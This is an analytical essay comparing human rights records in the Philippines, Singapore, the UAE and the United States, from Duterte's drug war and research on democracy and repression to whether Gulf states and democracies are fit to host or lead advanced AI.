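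Hill (2013), in *The Concept of Personal Integrity Rights in Empirical Research*, says a state violates physical integrity if it uses force without proper legal review, with excessive severity, or to punish something that should not be a crime. Duterte's killings lacked proper review and were excessively severe. Singapore's hangings largely meet the review requirement, despite presumptions that help the prosecution, but they still count as violations on Hill's reading of international law. He points out that researchers usually judge governments by international standards but judge executions by domestic law, and so leave legal ones out. The standard datasets on repression therefore make Singapore's record look better than it would if they applied international standards to executions too.

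The comparison also does not isolate the effect of democracy. Singapore's income per person is about twenty times that of the Philippines, so it can afford well-paid police and fast courts, and voters with fast courts have less reason to want a leader like Duterte. The Philippines also had abusive police under Marcos's dictatorship. Wealth and administration probably explain some of the difference between the two countries, and cancelling elections alone would not have made the Philippines richer or better administered.

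### Ranked 97th, with 58 points

The World Justice Project ranked the Philippines 97th of 143 for the rule of law in 2025, 81 places below Singapore. Freedom House scored the Philippines higher, with 58 points to Singapore's 48. The killings and the elections only partly explain why the Philippines does worse on the first measure and better on the second.

The right to life and security is one of eight items in one of the World Justice Project's eight factors, so it makes up one sixty-fourth of the score if the items count equally. Most of the gap between Singapore and the Philippines must come from other things, such as corruption, crime and the courts. The Philippines would still rank far below Singapore if its government stopped all police killings but changed nothing else.

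Freedom House's result comes mainly from politics. The Philippines gets 25 of the 40 points for political rights, against Singapore's 19, and 33 of the 60 for civil liberties, against 29. Filipinos choose between real rivals for president, and they can hold a march or form a union far more easily than Singaporeans. But Freedom House awards only four of its 100 points for protection from illegitimate force, and that is the most a government can lose on that indicator, however many people it kills. The Philippines' total score fell from 65 for 2015 to 62 for 2017, a period that includes the bloodiest months of the drug war.

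Neither index is a good guide to how likely the police are to kill someone. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative, which surveys human rights workers, is a better one. Bulatlat's *Philippines’ human rights record worse than average in Southeast Asia* (2026) reported that the initiative gave the Philippines 4.6 out of 10 for safety from the state, which covers arbitrary arrest, torture, disappearance and extrajudicial killing.

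### What democracy added later

Philippine journalists photographed the bodies and interviewed the families from the start. Their work had some effect at the time. Duterte took the police off the drug war twice in 2017, first after officers strangled a South Korean businessman inside the national police headquarters and then after the outcry over Kian delos Santos. He sent them back within two months each time.

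He also punished his critics. Prosecutors brought several charges against Maria Ressa, who later shared the Nobel Peace Prize and whose news site Rappler had reported on the killings. Leila de Lima, a senator who had opened an inquiry into the killings, spent nearly seven years in detention, no safer during that time than a dissident in Singapore. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025*, two witnesses have since testified that they were coerced into making false allegations against her.

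Duterte was still popular in June 2022, when the limit of one six-year term for Philippine presidents forced him from office. Killings fell under his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the dictator's son, but researchers at the University of the Philippines still count hundreds of drug-related killings a year. The US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* recorded that courts had dismissed politically motivated charges against Ressa and de Lima. De Lima won a seat in the lower house in 2025.

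In 2024 both houses of Congress held hearings on the drug war. A retired police colonel described a system of cash rewards for killings, and Duterte told senators that he had kept a death squad as mayor. On 11 March 2025 Philippine police arrested him at Manila airport on an ICC warrant and put him on a plane to the Netherlands the same day.

Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty (Agence France-Presse, *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026). He faces three counts of murder or attempted murder as crimes against humanity, for deaths between 2013 and 2018. The Straits Times reports that prosecutors will present more than 80 alleged murders as a sample of the whole. They say he created, funded and armed the death squads. Nazhat Shameem Khan, the deputy prosecutor, told the judges that he had been "clear and unapologetic" about his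 aim (Gavilan, *ICC deputy prosecutor*, 2026). His lawyers deny that there was a national policy of killing and say he is not responsible for murders that police or gunmen may have committed. The judges are unlikely to reach a verdict before 2028, when he will be 82 or 83.

It is unclear how much credit democracy deserves for this, because the arrest followed a falling-out between the Marcos and Duterte families. Marcos had won in 2022 with Duterte's daughter Sara as his running mate, and for two years he refused to help the ICC. In November 2024, after the families had fallen out, Sara Duterte, by then vice-president, said she had arranged for someone to kill Marcos if anyone killed her. The lower house, led by Marcos's cousin, impeached her in February 2025, and her father was arrested five weeks later. It is hard to believe that he would be in The Hague if the two families were still allies.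 The public had not turned on him either, since in May, while he was in detention, voters in Davao elected him mayor again.

A defender of democracy can accept all of this. Politicians seldom investigate abuses purely out of conscience, and one purpose of rival parties is to ensure that somebody benefits from exposing the last government. Singapore has never had such a rival in power. In 2011 a group of former detainees asked for a commission of inquiry into detentions under the Internal Security Act, and the government refused. Nobody has faced trial over Operation Coldstore or Operation Spectrum. South Korea and Taiwan reopened their political trials only after becoming democracies.

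A Singaporean can fairly answer that Singapore had far less to investigate. Besides, political rivals pursue justice only when it suits them. Philippine courts have convicted police officers in only a handful of the thousands of killings, and no powerful political family stands to gain from pursuing the ordinary officers who fired the shots.

The ICC's role also depended on an elected Philippine government's decision to join the court in 2011. Duterte pulled the country out in 2019, but the court kept its jurisdiction over earlier crimes. Singapore has never joined. The next case may be harder because US sanctions on the court could stop it from functioning.

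### The threshold

The Philippines and Singapore are only two countries. Political scientists have compared repression across most of the world since the 1980s, and nearly all have found that democracies kill, torture and imprison fewer people for political reasons. For a long time they assumed that each step towards democracy reduced repression.

Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, tested that assumption on data from 1976 to 1996. An ordinary regression draws one straight line through all the countries, so it would show a steady improvement even if all the improvement came at one end. To avoid this, they used one method that fits a separate short line around each part of the scale and joins the lines into a curve, and another that treats every level of democracy as a separate category. With both methods, they found that democracy made no difference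 to repression below about 8 on a common ten-point scale, and that above this level repression fell roughly in line with each further step.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2005), Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues studied which parts of democracy matter for human rights. They split Polity, a widely used measure of democracy, into its components, such as limits on the executive and competition between parties. They measured abuse from 1976 to 2001 with the Political Terror Scale, which researchers compile from the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. At level 1, political murder and torture are extremely rare. At level 3, political imprisonment is extensive and political murders may be common. At level 5, terror extends to the whole population.

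| Competition between parties | Average abuse (1 is best, 5 worst) | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.15 | 13 |
| Repressed | 2.98 | 952 |
| Suppressed | 3.00 | 477 |
| Factional | 3.11 | 473 |
| Transitional | 2.76 | 404 |
| Full multiparty competition | 1.58 | 454 |

Almost all of the improvement comes at the last step. Limits on the executive show a similar jump, but they have much less effect on their own. Countries with the strongest limits but without full competition averaged 2.77, while those with both averaged 1.51. Elections without either were, if anything, associated with more abuse. Reaching 6 out of 10 on Polity's combined scale, the usual cut-off for calling a country a democracy, did not predict a significant improvement.

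Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attribute this to accountability. Holding elections gives a president a reason not to jail rivals only if the president expects to lose office, because the winner could then follow that precedent and jail the loser. This explanation fits political prisoners well but the drug war badly, because Duterte's victims were never going to take power and do the same to him.

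### Doubts about the data

As with free speech, some of this pattern is true by definition. Hill notes that a government which locks up its opponents loses points for both democracy and physical integrity. The sociologist Helen Fein thought repression was worst in the middle of the scale, because rulers who have opened up a little face challengers they have not learned to tolerate. But *When do democracies repress less* (2021) explains that Polity's scores also partly reflect political violence, which could by itself make repression look worst in the middle.

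Another difficulty is that observers have become better at finding abuse. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that Amnesty and the State Department now look harder and count more things as violations, so a country that has improved can keep the same score. He used many sources together to estimate the true level of repression, which cannot be observed directly. His model let the standard behind the yearly reports change but held the standard for records of mass killings fixed. On his estimates, respect for physical integrity had improved since about 1980, while the raw scores showed little change. Our World in Data publishes a later version of these estimates, covering 1946 to 2019.

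David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the model gave mass killings far too much weight. When they replaced the data on torture and political imprisonment with random numbers, the improvement still appeared. The dispute is mainly about trends, so it matters less for comparing the Philippines with Singapore. A free press makes a country's abuses more visible, but Singapore could not have hidden thousands of killings in a city full of foreign diplomats and bankers.

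In *State Repression and the Tyrannical Peace* (2007), Christian Davenport found that single-party regimes were generally less repressive than other autocracies. A party that reaches into unions, schools and neighbourhoods has ways to keep control other than repression. Singapore fits this description of a single-party regime fairly well, although its ruling party allows opponents to stand for election.

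Davenport's earlier *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* (2004) separated killing from political restrictions in 137 countries, a distinction that suits the Philippines and Singapore even better. Democracy may reduce both, which he called pacifying repression, or only the killing, which he called taming it. He found that full democracies generally had less of both, but that becoming democratic tended to increase both, especially the restrictions. Limits on the executive reduced most combinations of the two, but made it more likely that a state would combine few restrictions with a lot of violence. This describes Duterte's Philippines well, where newspapers could print pictures of the dead. Singapore fits Davenport's description of tamed repression, with little killing but many restrictions, though it is not a democracy.

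Recent work has not overturned the threshold. WFD's review concludes that only consolidated democracies reliably commit fewer violations of physical integrity. It rates the evidence as strong but relies heavily on older studies, including Davenport and Armstrong, so it does not independently confirm the threshold. Basedau (2026) reviewed 66 cross-national studies of a related question, armed conflict within countries, and found support for only a modest pacifying effect of democracy. Ending repression once it has begun is a separate problem. *Stopping state repression* (Davenport and Appel 2022) describes large-scale state violence as sticky, because it tends to continue until something disturbs it. In the Philippines, a change of president reduced the killing but did not end it.

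### What an average can say about two countries

The Philippines does not contradict these studies, because they gave no strong reason to expect it to do better than Singapore. Polity gave the Philippines 8 out of 10 for most of the three decades after the dictatorship fell in 1986. That score is comfortably above the usual cut-off for a democracy, but it is on the edge of Davenport and Armstrong's threshold and below the level at which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a reliable benefit. Singapore is well below both. Among countries below the threshold, regime type hardly predicts abuse, and records vary widely.

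They also bear on whether to trust a country's record or its institutions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used both to predict each country's level of abuse five years later. The current record was a strong predictor, and among countries with the same record, full democracies had less predicted abuse. In one version of their model, reaching the top level on all the main components of democracy offset a current record about two steps worse on the five-point scale. In another, which controlled for income but had a third fewer observations, it outweighed any possible difference in records. The size of the effect relative to a country's record is therefore very uncertain, but it applies only to full democracies, which excludes a country like the Philippines.

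An average is also a poor guide to what Singapore would gain by changing. Countries that reached full competition within five years had excellent records afterwards, no matter how uncompetitive they had been before. But Singapore's police already kill almost nobody, so it has less to gain than most countries. Davenport's finding about the process of democratisation also gives a cautious Singaporean some reason to worry about stopping halfway.

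The studies support a narrower premise than defenders of the rights-based argument usually state. On average, full democracies protect people from killing and torture much better than other states do. Anyone who applies this to a particular democracy has to show that it is above the threshold. Competitive elections are not enough to show this, since the Philippines held them throughout the drug war.

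## The United Arab Emirates as a host for advanced AI

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) already has a role in advanced AI, while Singapore and the Philippines are unlikely to lead in it. The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, led in practice by Abu Dhabi, the largest. The country bans political parties, and its only national elections fill half the seats of an advisory council. Yet since 2025 the United States has helped it build one of the world's largest AI computing sites.

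### The agreements with the United States

In Abu Dhabi in May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, launched a project to build an AI campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the planned campus has a capacity of 5 gigawatts and is larger than any other outside the United States. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that in return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States.

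Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, the company that builds the country's data centres. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that G42 and an Abu Dhabi state fund set up in 2024. MGX helped found the American Stargate venture and has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

Chips have arrived more slowly than the first announcements suggested. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of G42's yearly share under the preliminary deal. G42 must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". American companies need separate licences for chips in their own Emirati data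 centres, and Microsoft has received some.

By December 2026 G42's data centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned total. In March, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April its armed forces threatened Stargate UAE. Reuters reports that officials now expect to spread the campus's later phases around the country, possibly with some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned.

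The UAE is therefore a host rather than an AI steward. American companies develop the models, and Washington can stop the supply of new chips. But the UAE can seize the buildings that house the machines, or threaten to, and it can also use the machines. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. Whether the machines should be there thus depends partly on how those agencies treat people.

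### 37th for the rule of law, 18 points for freedom

The World Justice Project ranked the UAE 37th of 143 for the rule of law in 2025, sixty places above the Philippines. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives it 18 points out of 100, forty fewer than the Philippines. The monarchy explains only part of that low score, because the UAE does poorly on civil liberties (13 of 60 points, less than half of Singapore's 29) as well as political rights (5 of 40). It gets no points for independent courts or free media and 1 out of 4 for due process.

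The higher ranking has some basis in fact. About nine in ten UAE residents told Gallup in 2025 that they felt safe walking alone at night. Foreign companies can take contract disputes to English-language commercial courts with judges from abroad. Christians and Hindus worship openly. In 2020 the government issued a decree allowing unmarried couples to live together, though it could reverse the change the same way.

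The government treats people who ask for political change very differently. In 2011, 133 Emiratis signed a petition for an elected parliament with real powers. Two years later, the government tried 94 people, including several of the signatories, on charges of plotting to seize power through al-Islah, an Islamist association. The court in the "UAE94" trial convicted 69 of them, with sentences of up to 15 years and no right of appeal. Many of the defendants said interrogators had tortured them. The government kept dozens in detention after their sentences ended, officially for counselling against extremism.

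In December 2023, while Dubai was hosting the United Nations climate conference, the authorities put more than 80 people on trial, most of whom had already been defendants in a 2013 trial. Prosecutors accused them of founding a terrorist organisation, the Justice and Dignity Committee, and said this was a different crime from the one in the first trial. Human rights groups said it was largely the same conduct. In July 2024 the court sentenced 43 defendants to life in prison and ten others to between 10 and 15 years. It dismissed the cases against 24 more, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced them to life as well.

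The defendants included Ahmed Mansoor, an engineer who had signed the 2011 petition and become the country's best-known human rights activist. In August 2016 he received a text message with a link that promised secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He sent it to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the link would have installed Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Police arrested him in March 2017. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison for insulting the state and spreading false information online, and he received another 15 years in the 2024 trial. He has spent most of his imprisonment in solitary confinement.

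Surveillance reaches people much less prominent than Mansoor. Freedom House's internet freedom page, *United Arab Emirates*, describes monitoring, arrests and harassment of ordinary users for peaceful posts. Reuters revealed in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped an Abu Dhabi company, DarkMatter, hack the phones of activists and journalists for the government. That December the *New York Times* reported that ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a spying tool, which its makers denied. The Associated Press found that ToTok's only registered shareholder was G42, whose chief executive, Peng Xiao, had previously run a DarkMatter subsidiary. None of this proves that anyone will use Stargate UAE for spying, but a government that already intercepts messages could use advanced models to read far more of them than its analysts can.

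Citizens are about a tenth of the UAE's population. Most of the rest are migrant workers whose right to stay depends on a job. The government has made it easier to change employers, requires companies to pay wages through banks and forbids them to keep workers' passports, though many still do. Workers cannot strike or form unions. As in Singapore, migrants come by choice and usually earn more than they would at home. But they can quickly be imprisoned for protesting. In July 2024 Bangladeshis in the UAE demonstrated against the government of Bangladesh, and within days an Emirati court sentenced three of them to life in prison and 54 others to ten or eleven years. The UAE's president pardoned all 57 that September, after Bangladesh's new leader asked him to.

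The UAE is therefore a poor example of a rights-respecting autocracy. Like Hong Kong, it ranks high for the rule of law but gives the government's critics little protection.

### Sudan

The gravest charges against the UAE concern harm to people abroad, in Sudan's war. Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the war has killed at least 59,000 people. In October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, after an 18-month siege. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the mass killings that followed were "indicators of a genocidal path" (UN Human Rights Council, *Sudan*, 2026).

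In September 2026 the same mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a transnational network had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign fighters. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* that up to 2,000 Colombian contractors helped operate drones and other advanced weapons. The mission attributed a significant role to "individuals and entities operating from, registered in, or linked to" the UAE, wording that leaves open whether the government was responsible.

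Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (2026) traces hundreds of the Colombians to Global Security Services Group, an Abu Dhabi company whose founder is a senior official in the presidential court. One contractor told Human Rights Watch that he passed through no immigration control, received no passport stamp and went straight to a military base at Ghiyathi, where Emiratis trained him. Videos also showed contractors at military facilities in the UAE. In 2024, the RSF's enemies intercepted another group of Colombians with Bulgarian mortar shells, which France 24 traced to Emirati army stocks.

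In December 2026 the organisation went further, in findings republished in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). It interviewed seven Colombian fighters and 11 former RSF officers. Three people from each group said that Emirati authorities sent instructions to the Colombians and to RSF commanders through an encrypted chat app. Ten of the 11 officers had defected to the Sudanese army, which wants the world to blame the UAE, so their testimony alone would be weak evidence. But the Colombians have no such motive, and their accounts match those of the officers.

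The UAE denies the accusations against it. *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan* (Ata, 2026) reports a statement by its diplomats in Geneva that it had provided no "arms or any related materiel to any party" since the war began. They condemned abuses by both sides and called for an arms embargo on all of Sudan. The National (2026) reported that the government told the UN mission it had investigated and found no evidence linking companies under its jurisdiction to mercenaries. Sudan also took the UAE to the International Court of Justice, accusing it of complicity in genocide. The court removed the case from its list in May 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, and did not rule on the facts.

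The denial is hard to reconcile with the evidence about the bases. A private company might recruit mercenaries without the government's knowledge, but it could hardly train them at an army base in a state as centralised as the UAE. The claim that officers directed operations inside Sudan is less certain because it depends on a few witnesses. The UN mission also accuses the Sudanese army of war crimes, including strikes on a hospital that killed at least 70 people. It has only begun to investigate the army's own foreign suppliers.

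### Rights at home and abroad

If the evidence on Sudan is right, a government's record at home may be a poor guide to how it treats foreigners, who would be most of the people an AI steward affects. The UAE provides safe streets, good hospitals and free schooling to Emiratis who avoid politics, but people in the Sudanese city of El Fasher may have encountered fighters it trained.

A government's record at home is better evidence of how it will treat foreigners when its restraint is voluntary than when courts, voters or investors impose it. Foreigners usually have no access to the country's courts and no money in its banks, so they gain nothing if the government behaves well only because judges would overrule it or investors would leave. They have more reason for hope if its rulers believe that beating people is wrong. But voluntary restraint is less secure, for the reasons that Hong Kong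 illustrates.

Democracies also do badly on this test. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad, partly to keep them out of reach of American judges, and tortured some of them. Since September 2025, the American military has been blowing up boats it suspects of carrying drugs, killing more than 100 people without trial by the end of that year. Duterte's police killed far more, but the principle is much the same, and the victims at sea had even less influence over the government that killed them. Voters seldom punish a government for harming foreigners because they do not expect to be harmed themselves, which is also why Philippine voters did not punish Duterte.

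Democracy still gives foreigners some protection. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, and in 2014 a Senate committee published a damning summary of its report on the CIA's torture programme. In 2019 Congress voted to end American support for the war in Yemen, where the UAE was then fighting, though Trump vetoed the resolution. No Emirati newspaper or legislature could investigate the base at Ghiyathi. But the American remedies came years after the harm, and no senior official went to prison for the torture.

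The war in Sudan is another test of democracies, because many of them are on good terms with the UAE. Human Rights Watch complains in *Why Isn't the EU Calling Out the UAE for Its Role* (2026) that European governments refer only to "external actors" to protect their economic and security ties. An adviser to Sudan's army-led government made a similar complaint about Britain, which according to allAfrica was still licensing military exports to the UAE in October 2026. The adviser represents one side in the war, but Britain can hardly claim to be unaware of the allegations. The United States has been pressing for an arms embargo on all of Sudan, over Russian objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN extends partial Sudan arms embargo for a month while talks continue* (2026). At the same time, it is licensing chips for a company that the Emirati national security adviser controls.

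### Who argues from rights

The American government's reasons for the agreement are strategic and financial. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the chip approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance". Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, treats the approvals as part of "Compute Diplomacy", the use of computing power to bind partners to the United States. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the Gulf states would buy from China's Huawei if Washington refused to sell. The Gulf also has cheap energy, and its investment helps pay for data centres in America.

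The chip deals may also have had less public reasons. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026 that, four days before Trump's second inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. The White House denies that this influenced the deals. If it did, the decision to share advanced AI with an autocracy was partly due to a private payment that American voters knew nothing about, which would weaken any claim that democratic control had made the decision a good one.

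Most opponents of the deal have not raised human rights either. Members of Congress worried that China would obtain the chips or access to them, and others objected to building so much computing power outside the United States. Iran's attacks raised the further worry that the facilities could be bombed. These objections are serious, but they would apply equally even if the UAE fully respected its dissidents' rights.

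OpenAI came closest to a rights-based defence. It made Stargate UAE the first project in a programme to help countries build what it called democratic AI, which was supposed to prevent governments from using AI to amass control. It is hard to see how a data centre in Abu Dhabi does that. The company can refuse to let a customer use its models for surveillance, but only if it detects the misuse and is willing to offend its host.

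The best-known debate about Gulf money began in July 2025, when a message to staff from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, leaked. Amodei had argued in a 2024 essay that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI, partly "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him telling staff that the company would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". He called the idea that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

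Amodei wanted the investments to be "purely financial", giving the investors no control. But *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he also expected the prospect of more money to give them "some soft power". He described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by getting ever closer to the Gulf governments. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. By September 2025, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was a "significant" investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). In February 2026, MGX helped lead a $30 billion funding round.

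The memo acknowledges a moral downside but justifies accepting it by the need to compete. This could be a rights-based argument if having Anthropic at the frontier protected people better than having a rival there. However, every laboratory can believe this of itself, and if they all act on it, the Gulf governments will end up with shares in every one. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* objected more directly, citing prisoners of conscience and the treatment of migrant workers. Influence over the companies is a greater danger than the extra income, which probably matters little to Abu Dhabi because its state funds already hold well over a trillion dollars.

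One can reasonably argue that refusing to supply the UAE with chips would help nobody. Mansoor would still be in prison if G42 had bought its chips from Huawei, and the RSF's massacres of civilians do not depend on data centres. Supplying the chips at least gives the American government something to withhold. But European governments already avoid naming the UAE over Sudan to protect trade, and the United States would have a stronger reason to keep quiet if it had billions of dollars' worth of computers in Abu Dhabi. Washington could have asked for Mansoor's release, or for inspectors at Ghiyathi, before it licensed the first chip, but the conditions it has made public concern security and reporting.

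## Singapore and the United States compared as AI stewards

American officials justified the Gulf chip deals on strategic and financial grounds. The best-known arguments that democracies ought to lead in AI come from the heads of two American companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both companies would gain from some of the policies they recommend, such as limits on Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but does not make the arguments wrong.

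### The case for democratic leadership

In July 2024 Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI, or authoritarian governments would use it to expand their own power. "There is no third option," he added (quoted in AllSides, *Who will control the future of AI?*, 2024). He called the two possibilities "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI", according to Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024). Amodei made his own case in essays of October 2024 and January 2026, and Anthropic published a policy paper in May 2026. Their reasons concern rights, accountability and security.

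On rights, OODA Loop (2024) quotes Altman's prediction that authoritarian regimes would make companies hand over user data and would develop new ways to spy on their citizens. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, explains why AI could make repression worse than ever. An autocrat now needs people to carry out his orders, and most people will not be inhumane beyond a certain point. With enough armed drones and AI surveillance, he would not need those people. He could have an AI system read the whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with him, including people who have never said so. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that China's security agencies have already used facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone.

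Anthropic also makes an argument from accountability. It expects the political system in which the most advanced AI is built to shape the rules for its use, and believes that this responsibility should rest with "democratically elected governments". Amodei adds that the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's AI and have no say in what it does. This is a version of the argument from procedural legitimacy and has the same gap, because a Kenyan has no say in what the American government does either.

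Most of the policy advice is based on security concerns. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its rivals were better off joining. He thinks speed matters because each generation of AI helps build the next, so the leader may become impossible to catch. Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening its export controls, and that a closer race would push companies and governments to neglect safety.

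These are good reasons to want a friendly country ahead of a hostile one, but they have little to do with elections. Two democracies a month apart in AI development would also be tempted to cut corners, and a friendly autocracy could use a long lead as carefully as a democracy could.

The autocracy that Altman, Amodei and Anthropic have in mind is China, which Freedom House scores at 9 out of 100. The United States clearly protects rights better than China does. But if that is the reason for preferring the United States, it also has to hold when the comparison is with autocracies that protect rights fairly well.

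An essay in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a president who invades other countries. The objection has some force against his 2024 essay but less against the later one, in which he ranks the holders of AI by how much they worry him. He puts democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of autocracies that merely host large data centres. He weighs how much AI a government has and how repressive it has been, as well as how it came to power. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on them, and notes that their safeguards against using the army and intelligence services at home are eroding in some places.

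ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes Anthropic for treating its views on China as articles of faith. Anthropic offers evidence about Chinese surveillance and chip supplies, but much less for the assumption that an American lead would go well. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark rejects the strategy of seeking an American lead because he expects a race to produce AI that no government can control. If he is right, it matters little which government wins or has the better rights record.

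### What Singapore does in AI

No company or institute in Singapore trains the most advanced AI models. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, largely adapts free models from American and Chinese companies to make SEA-LION, a family of models that handle Southeast Asian languages well. The government has had more influence as a host and a writer of guidelines.

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, to agree on what AI safety research the world needs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides this research into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. It focuses on research that rivals have reason to share, since no country gains when another country's AI escapes control. Few other governments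 could have had Americans and Chinese draft such a document together that spring. However, the document only lists research problems and doesn't oblige anyone to work on them.

In January 2026 Singapore's media and technology regulator published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It advises companies to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, to make specific people responsible for it, to test and monitor it, and to tell users what it can do. Josephine Teo, the minister who launched the framework, had in 2019 ordered an opposition party to post corrections under Singapore's online falsehoods law.

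Singapore is not an AI steward and has no prospect of becoming one soon. Comparing it with the United States is useful for testing the rights-based argument, but not for deciding where to build data centres.

### Two records side by side

Some figures in the comparison come from outside the democracy and rule of law indices. The Death Penalty Information Center, an American research group, counted 47 executions in the United States in 2025. Mapping Police Violence, a project that collects news reports and public records, has recently counted more than 1,100 killings by American police a year. The imprisonment rates are rounded from the World Prison Brief, a database at the University of London. The American rank in the index published by Reporters Without Borders (RSF) comes from The Intellectualist's *U.S. Falls to 64th in Press Freedom* (2026).

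| | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| World Justice Project, overall score, 2025 | 0.78 (16th) | 0.68 (27th) |
| World Justice Project, rank for fundamental rights | 39th of 140 (2022) | 42nd of 143 (2025) |
| Freedom House, political rights (2025 edition) | 19 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Freedom House, civil liberties (2025 edition) | 29 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | about 0.3 | 0.57 |
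| RSF, press freedom rank, 2026 | 123rd of 180 | 64th of 180 |
| Executions, 2025 | 17 (2.8 per million people) | 47 (0.14 per million) |
| Killings by police, per year | almost none | over 1,100 (more than 3 per million) |
| Prisoners per 100,000 people | under 200 | about 540 |

Singapore has a clear lead in the first row, but most of it comes from honest administration, public order and efficient courts. On fundamental rights, the World Justice Project ranked the United States three places below Singapore's rank three years earlier. This is a tie, given that the rankings are from different years and cover slightly different numbers of countries. Freedom House rates the United States far higher on both civil liberties and elections.

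The rates at which the state kills people in Singapore and the United States are closer than either country's reputation suggests. Executions and police killings together come to about 3 deaths per million people in Singapore in 2025, though that figure varies widely from year to year, and to between 3 and 4 in the United States. Many of the Americans whom police shoot are armed and threatening someone, and the law of any country would allow some of those shootings. The prisoners Singapore executed had trials, but most were hanged for carrying drugs, whereas American states execute only murderers. An innocent person is probably less likely to be killed by the state in Singapore than in the United States, but a drug courier is at greater risk there than almost anywhere in America.

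The American record is also getting worse. Nord and colleagues put the country's V-Dem score for liberal democracy at 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, an unusually large fall for one year. The *Global Democracy Report* (2026) from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, says the United States has hit 50-year lows. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated one of eight areas of American democracy stable, five under pressure and two of serious concern for July to October 2026. Freedom House's total score for the country fell from 84 to 81 in its 2026 edition. Even so, the United States would still score above Singapore on V-Dem's index after another fall as large as the one in 2025.

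### How the weights decide the winner

The United States leads Singapore by 0.35 on civil liberties and by about 0.38 on political rights, as fractions of Freedom House's maximum scores, so Singapore could match it overall only by leading on physical integrity. If all three count equally, Singapore needs a lead of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which it plainly does not have. If physical integrity counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, it needs a lead of 0.36. If physical integrity counts for two thirds and the others for a sixth each, it needs a lead of 0.18.

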